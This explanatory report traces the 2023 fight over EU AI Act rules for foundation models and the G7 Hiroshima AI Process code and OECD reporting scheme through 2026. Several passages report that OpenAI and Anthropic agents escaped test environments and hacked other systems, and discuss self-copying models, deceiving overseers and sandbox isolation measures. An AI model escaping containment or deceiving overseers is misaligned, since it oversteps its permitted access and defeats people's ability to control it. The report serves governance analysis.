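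Macron was more specific in a video message to a start-up event in Paris on 17 November. He said the EU should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", and that its rules should be "controlled, not punitive" (*France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation*, Manila Bulletin, 2023).

Scholz had hosted Macron and ministers from both countries in Hamburg on 9 and 10 October, with AI high on the agenda. His economy minister, Robert Habeck, and digital minister, Volker Wissing, negotiated for Germany over the Act. Wissing made Macron's argument more bluntly. He told Reuters, as quoted by DailyAI, that Europe could compete with the world's leaders in AI only if it regulated "the applications and not the technology". The November joint paper committed Scholz's government to this view in detail, but it is hard to infer from it what he personally thought of the dangers.

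### What the three governments proposed

By autumn, negotiators had made progress on a tiered approach, with stricter requirements for more powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then asked Spain, which was chairing the Council, to change course. Parliament officials walked out in response, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023).

The three governments set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper" (the EU's term for an informal discussion document) dated 18 November. They supported comprehensive regulation of AI and welcomed the Act, but objected to binding rules for foundation models. They wrote that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. They therefore distinguished the models from the general-purpose systems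 that companies build on them, and wanted the law to cover only the systems.

For the models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The phrase sounds like a contradiction, and Reuters did not resolve it by describing the commitments as "voluntary, but binding" in a report carried by Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023). The compulsory part was a model card, a document that each developer would have to publish for each foundation model. It would explain how the model worked, what it could do and where its limits lay. The governments gave examples of the contents:

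- the number of parameters, which is a rough measure of a model's size
- intended uses and possible limitations
- results of studies on bias
- results of red-teaming for security

Developers' best practices would determine the details. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report each other's breaches to it. The authorities would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct themselves during an observation period, the EU could consider penalties, but only after analysing the failures and carrying out an impact assessment.

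The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach" to foundation models but did not explain why in the text. According to Brussels Signal, the concern was that buyers might trust smaller European developers less if they faced lighter rules, and that those developers could lose customers as a result. This concern is slightly at odds with the governments' wish for lighter rules for all developers.

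The codes of conduct could follow the principles "defined at the G7 level through the Hiroshima process", which the G7 had published less than three weeks earlier. So three G7 members wanted to use the voluntary G7 text in place of binding EU rules. The Commission had welcomed the same text in *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles*, saying it would "complement" those rules, and the Hiroshima communiqué allowed both positions.

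### The argument over foundation models

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, made the best-known case against regulating models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), he compared a foundation model to the programming language C. Governments ban malware written in C but not the language itself, and he saw nothing in the behaviour of foundation models that justified treating them differently.

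The comparison with a programming language is weaker than it looks, because a language does not contain the knowledge needed to write a particular piece of malware, whereas a capable model may produce one on request. A general-purpose model's faults also carry over into thousands of other products. If the law covers only those products, a small company that builds a medical chatbot is responsible for errors in a model that it can neither inspect nor repair. The model cards that the three governments proposed would partly address this by passing information from the developer to such companies, but they would not oblige anyone to fix the faults they report.

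Their objection to "un-tested norms" was better founded. In 2023 there were no settled methods for measuring how dangerous a foundation model was, and a badly chosen legal test could have burdened European developers without making anyone safer.

Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, wrote that the three governments had changed position under pressure from their domestic AI companies. Fortune (2023) named Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, whose backers included SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been Macron's digital minister until 2022, led the company's lobbying. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, publicly objected that former ministers should not lobby on subjects they used to handle.

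The companies lobbied, and their arguments closely resembled the governments', but this does not prove that they wrote the policy. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* called the paper a "U-turn", which is an exaggeration in France's case. Months earlier, Macron's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had criticised the Parliament's version as excessive, as AI Business reported in *France*. But Cédric O was making the same complaint at the time, saying that the Parliament's approach in effect prohibited European language models, so he could have influenced the French position even then. France also had an economic reason to protect a promising company, regardless of the lobbying.

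The Parliament insisted on binding rules for foundation models in the final law. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that dropping these rules would make the Act "a historic failure". In *Last minute national objections to the EU's AI Act are a mistake*, Sayeedi (2023) conceded that the French and German arguments seemed sensible at first glance, given how far the EU lagged behind the United States, but rejected them.

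### The December compromise

The Parliament and the Council reached a deal late on 8 December. It kept the tiers, as well as binding rules for foundation models, which the law calls general-purpose AI models.

| Subject | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act, as agreed in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | codes of conduct | binding law, with codes of practice to help developers comply |
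| Tiers | none | extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| Information | a model card | technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Safety testing | red-teaming results as one possible item on the card | compulsory for models with systemic risk |
| Supervision | a governance body that could check the cards | an AI Office inside the Commission |
| Sanctions | none at first | fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

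The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. The Commission needs that flexibility because the amount of computing used to train a model only loosely indicates what it can do.

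The EU's threshold for training compute was a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 was at about twice the EU threshold. Mistral's models at the end of 2023 were below it.

France, Germany and Italy had therefore lost on the main question, but they gained some concessions. Developers could use codes of practice to show compliance, and the law exempted openly released models below the threshold from some of the paperwork. The exemption suited Mistral, which was giving away some of its models.

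Macron was not satisfied, and said in Toulouse on 11 December that the EU could choose to regulate faster and more strongly than its main competitors, but would then "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent", as quoted in Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder*. He objected in particular that Europe would have the world's toughest rules for foundation models. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) presented his remarks as opposition to EU regulation of AI in general. The longer quotation does not support that, and his government had endorsed the Act in writing three weeks before.

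He also overlooked how few models faced the heaviest duties. In December 2023 these fell mainly on American companies, though a French company that caught up would have faced them too. PYMNTS reported that Margrethe Vestager, a senior commissioner, argued the rules would help innovation because companies building on foundation models would know exactly what to look for.

France withheld its approval for several more weeks, then joined the other member states in a unanimous vote on 2 February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Some members of the Parliament were angry because they had heard for months that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American technology companies.

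### The rules in late 2026

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later. By then, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU threshold. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral, Aleph Alpha, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, much as the three governments had wanted in 2023, but companies that do not sign must still obey the law.

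The Commission could not enforce these duties during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority.

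## What the Hiroshima AI Process produced, 2023 to 2026

The leaders launched their talks on generative AI in May 2023 without saying what the talks should produce. By December the G7 had a report on risks, a set of principles, a voluntary code for developers and a plan for joint projects. Most of the work since then has gone into a questionnaire about the code, which 25 organisations had answered by May 2026.

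### From the September draft to the December framework

The digital ministers met online on 7 September 2023 to discuss a report that OECD staff had compiled over the summer with input from the G7 working group. In a statement published that day (G7, 2023), the ministers cited transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety as examples of the report's concerns, but did not mention weapons or loss of control.

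The leaders had asked for talks on generative AI, but the ministers widened the subject to "advanced AI systems", chiefly foundation models and generative AI. The ministers also wanted guardrails "based on risks", which the leaders had not mentioned in paragraph 38. They called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and attached ten draft principles.

The leaders approved the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct on 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order. In their statement (G7, 2023), they recognised "the need to manage risks" of AI, using the word "risks", which they had avoided in paragraph 38. They called on developers to commit to the code and told ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

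The G7 added an eleventh principle to the ten in the draft. It covers personal data and intellectual property, which the ministers had promised in September to keep considering. The G7 also added incident reporting to the principle on sharing information, and softened the one on technical standards by changing "alignment with" standards to their adoption "where appropriate".

Ministers endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The leaders endorsed it later that month, so Japan met even the stricter reading of its deadline. Cupać (2025), in *The Gender Code*, lists the four parts:

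- an analysis of the risks, challenges and opportunities of generative AI
- Guiding Principles, now for everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI
- the Code of Conduct for developers
- joint projects, such as research on detecting AI-generated disinformation

### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. The table groups the code's actions by purpose.

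| Purpose | Actions |
|---|---|
| Find and reduce risks | 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life<br>2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release |
| Inform others | 3. Report publicly on what systems can and cannot do<br>4. Share information and report incidents<br>5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management |
| Protect systems, data and users | 6. Secure model weights and other assets<br>7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks<br>11. Protect personal data and intellectual property |
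| Direct research and standards | 8. Prioritise research on reducing risks<br>9. Prioritise AI for problems such as climate change, health and education<br>10. Help to develop international technical standards |

Action 1 has the longest list of dangers. Several of them go well beyond paragraph 38:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI could make easier to develop
- cyberattacks, including the discovery of weaknesses to exploit
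- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- a chain reaction that could harm "an entire city"

The code of conduct does not use the phrase "loss of control". Its closest references are to self-copying models and, in action 4, "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities". A model that copies itself might be hard to shut down, but a developer could test for copying without testing whether the model deceives the people overseeing it. Biden's order covered such deception.

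The code also gives developers a lot of discretion, because they should attend to the listed risks only "as appropriate". The G7 wrote that systems posing "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights are not acceptable, but it set no threshold for "substantial". Biden and the EU used an amount of computing power to define the systems covered by their rules, but the G7 did not do this for the code.

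### What "voluntary" means

Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups can endorse the code. The G7 asked them to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" approaches, so it meant the code partly as a stopgap. The G7 also promised to work on ways of monitoring whether organisations kept their commitments.

The OECD now runs the monitoring scheme, called the Reporting Framework. An organisation commits to the code, answers a questionnaire and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full and lists the organisation on its website. According to the FAQ in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The FAQ adds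 that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

The only penalty in the FAQ is removal from the list. The OECD may remove an organisation that has not reported for more than a year, ignores requests for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts inconsistently with its answers. The OECD does not verify the answers, so it would probably have to learn of a false one from a journalist, a regulator or an employee. A company removed from the list would pay no fine and could keep selling the same system.

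### The Friends Group and the Reporting Framework

To win support beyond the G7, Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions at an OECD event on 2 May 2024. *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event* (Kishida, 2024) describes it as a voluntary group that would work to put the principles and the code into practice. Kishida also promised a GPAI centre in Tokyo for technical projects. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group.

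Not every member country's companies can report. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications recorded six countries that joined later in 2024: Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam. As of January 2026, only Israel's organisations among these were eligible for the Reporting Framework, which was open only to organisations from countries with certain ties to the OECD or GPAI.

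Italy made monitoring the code a priority of its 2024 presidency. Ministers asked the OECD for a monitoring mechanism at their March meeting, and the leaders backed the work at their summit in Apulia in June. That summer the OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) records. The ten countries did not include Italy or France.

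The Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections. The first reports appeared in April, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The scheme then grew slowly, reaching 24 reports by late November and 25 by 4 May 2026.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. It replaced many open questions with tick-boxes, marked which questions suit model developers, application developers and deployers, and added questions on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it. The OECD's published list (2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, along with a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. Anthropic and Google, which both reported in 2025, are not on the list, but organisations can report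 without pledging first.

### One question and OpenAI's answer

Under action 1 of the code, developers should test their systems "in secure environments". Question 2c of the OECD's original questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, is "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?"

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company uses secure testing environments mainly when it tests unreleased models that few people have seen, when a test involves sensitive data, and when a red-team exercise could leak information. The company wrote that it limits access to authorised users, keeps audit logs and monitors the environments.

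This shows that OpenAI accepted the practice, when it said it used the practice, and which controls it was willing to name. That is useful to a business customer, who could ask about each control before signing a contract. Readers cannot tell from this how strict the controls were, whether an outsider had inspected them, or whether every new model went through such tests.

A larger gap is that OpenAI did not explain in its 2025 answer how it would keep an AI agent from getting out. The controls it listed mainly keep unauthorised people out and record what happens inside. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from test environments. The disclosure does not make the 2025 answer false, but nobody could have judged the danger of an escape by reading it.

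The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is better on this point. It lists security measures for testing, including isolating the network, restricting outbound internet access and disabling high-impact capabilities. However, a company can tick all three in a few seconds without showing how well they work.

OpenAI was more specific about red-teaming. It wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had worked on GPT-4o before its launch, in many cases several months earlier. It also named two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo. It referred readers for the results to its system cards, the documents it publishes about individual models.

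Anthropic answered the same question with a single sentence. Most answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refer the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. The hub may well contain more information than OpenAI's answers do, but a reader comparing the two companies must assemble Anthropic's answers from pages that Anthropic can change at any time.

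### What the evaluations found

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, its own analysis of reports from 20 organisations. It found that many tested their systems by attacking them, and that some developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Large technology firms generally had more advanced methods than others, especially for risks to society. Few organisations outside that group used watermarks or similar tools to mark AI-generated content. The paper's abstract calls the findings "preliminary insights".

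In its press release, the OECD (2025) made a stronger claim, that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The analysis can establish only that the companies reported such steps, because it relies on what they wrote about themselves.

The most thorough study so far, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026. It draws on all 24 reports then available, 110 survey responses, and interviews with the scheme's designers, users and outside observers. The Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology produced it jointly. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one co-author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication, but the findings are not especially favorable to large companies.

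The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. This made the reports hard to compare, although enabling comparison was one of the scheme's main purposes. Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

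The study attributed part of the problem to the questions. Many were in effect yes-or-no questions about whether an organisation did something, so a company could say it had a privacy policy without explaining what was in it. Some developers under the heaviest public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on documents they had already published. Nine of the 24 reports came from Japan, seven from the United States, and none from France, Italy or the United Kingdom.

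About half the survey respondents had heard of the scheme but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the figure is a poor guide to the wider AI industry, where awareness may well be lower.

The study still found the scheme useful, because preparing a report made some companies clarify who was responsible for what and notice gaps in their policies. It called for clearer questions, more numbers and a note of which parts an independent auditor had checked. It also suggested that governments could consider good reports when buying AI systems, which would give companies a commercial reason to take part.

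Version 2.0 dealt with some of these complaints. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) accepts that it is an improvement but points out that the OECD still does not ask organisations which AI risks they face, or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole risk management process without naming any risks.

The questionnaire largely supports them. In question 1, on how they classify risks, organisations can tick a box for having "an internal taxonomy" without describing its contents. OpenAI answered the open version of that question in 2025 by listing eight types of risk, so here the new form could produce less information than the old one. A follow-up question does require organisations to explain how they decide when a severe risk becomes unreasonable, but examples of such risks are optional.

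The omission matters because companies, when left to choose, tend to leave out some of the risks that experts consider most severe. In the main part of the same study, Saeri and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because they were not publicly listed.

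### The case for voluntary reporting

The OECD argues that a common set of questions spreads good practice and makes companies less likely to face a different reporting scheme in every country. Jerry Sheehan, its director for science, technology and innovation, added in 2025 that openness builds trust and so speeds the adoption of AI. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* presents the scheme as a complement to regulation. Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that this could punish companies for admitting weaknesses.

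That last objection has some merit. A company that reports a failed test looks worse than one that doesn't disclose its failures, and because the scheme is voluntary, it can stop reporting. But the reports are public, so companies have an incentive to leave out failed tests even without a ranking. That may help explain why so few reports contain test results.

CAIDP, a member of the Friends Group's partner community, welcomed the reports as a step towards accountability but told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not protect human rights. It asked for enforceable laws, including a duty to shut down AI systems that evade human control.

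Voluntary reporting can also be a step towards legal requirements. Saeri and colleagues compare AI with climate reporting, which began with inconsistent voluntary disclosures, then moved to a common framework, and later became a legal requirement. They cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8%, relative to European peers, once the law required them to publish the figures. The comparison supports the OECD's work on common questions, but the cut the study measured came after reporting became compulsory, and emissions are much easier to measure than AI risks.

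### The G7 in 2025 and 2026

Canada's presidency in 2025 gave more attention to AI adoption. At Kananaskis in June, the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity and launched a plan to help businesses use AI. They intended to draw on the Hiroshima AI Process "to foster trust". In December, ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

The 2024 summit in Apulia was the last that all nine leaders from Hiroshima attended together. Sunak lost office the following month. Kishida stepped down that October after deciding not to run again for leader of his party, and Michel's term ended in November. Biden left office in January 2025, Trudeau in March and Scholz in May, after his party lost the German election. When Macron hosted the G7 at Evian in June 2026, only he, Meloni and von der Leyen remained.

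The leaders at Evian promised closer ties on AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Trump's executive order that month uses the same term for those who receive advanced models after the government does. If the leaders meant the same thing, they were discussing who should get early access to powerful models, which the Hiroshima code does not address.

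By autumn some governments were considering new institutions. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 22 September that he had talked to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people online. They issued a chair's statement on AI security that included setting up a high-level group of experts as one option (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*).

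These plans overlap with action 4 of the code, under which developers should share information about dangerous capabilities with governments. But an expert group could give governments an assessment of their own, rather than only what companies choose to write under the Reporting Framework. The G7's clearest use of the Hiroshima AI Process in 2026 was still the launch of version 2.0 in May, before either meeting.

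On 9 November Canada's prime minister published a further text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It calls for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", whereas the G7's standard phrase since 2023 had been "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.
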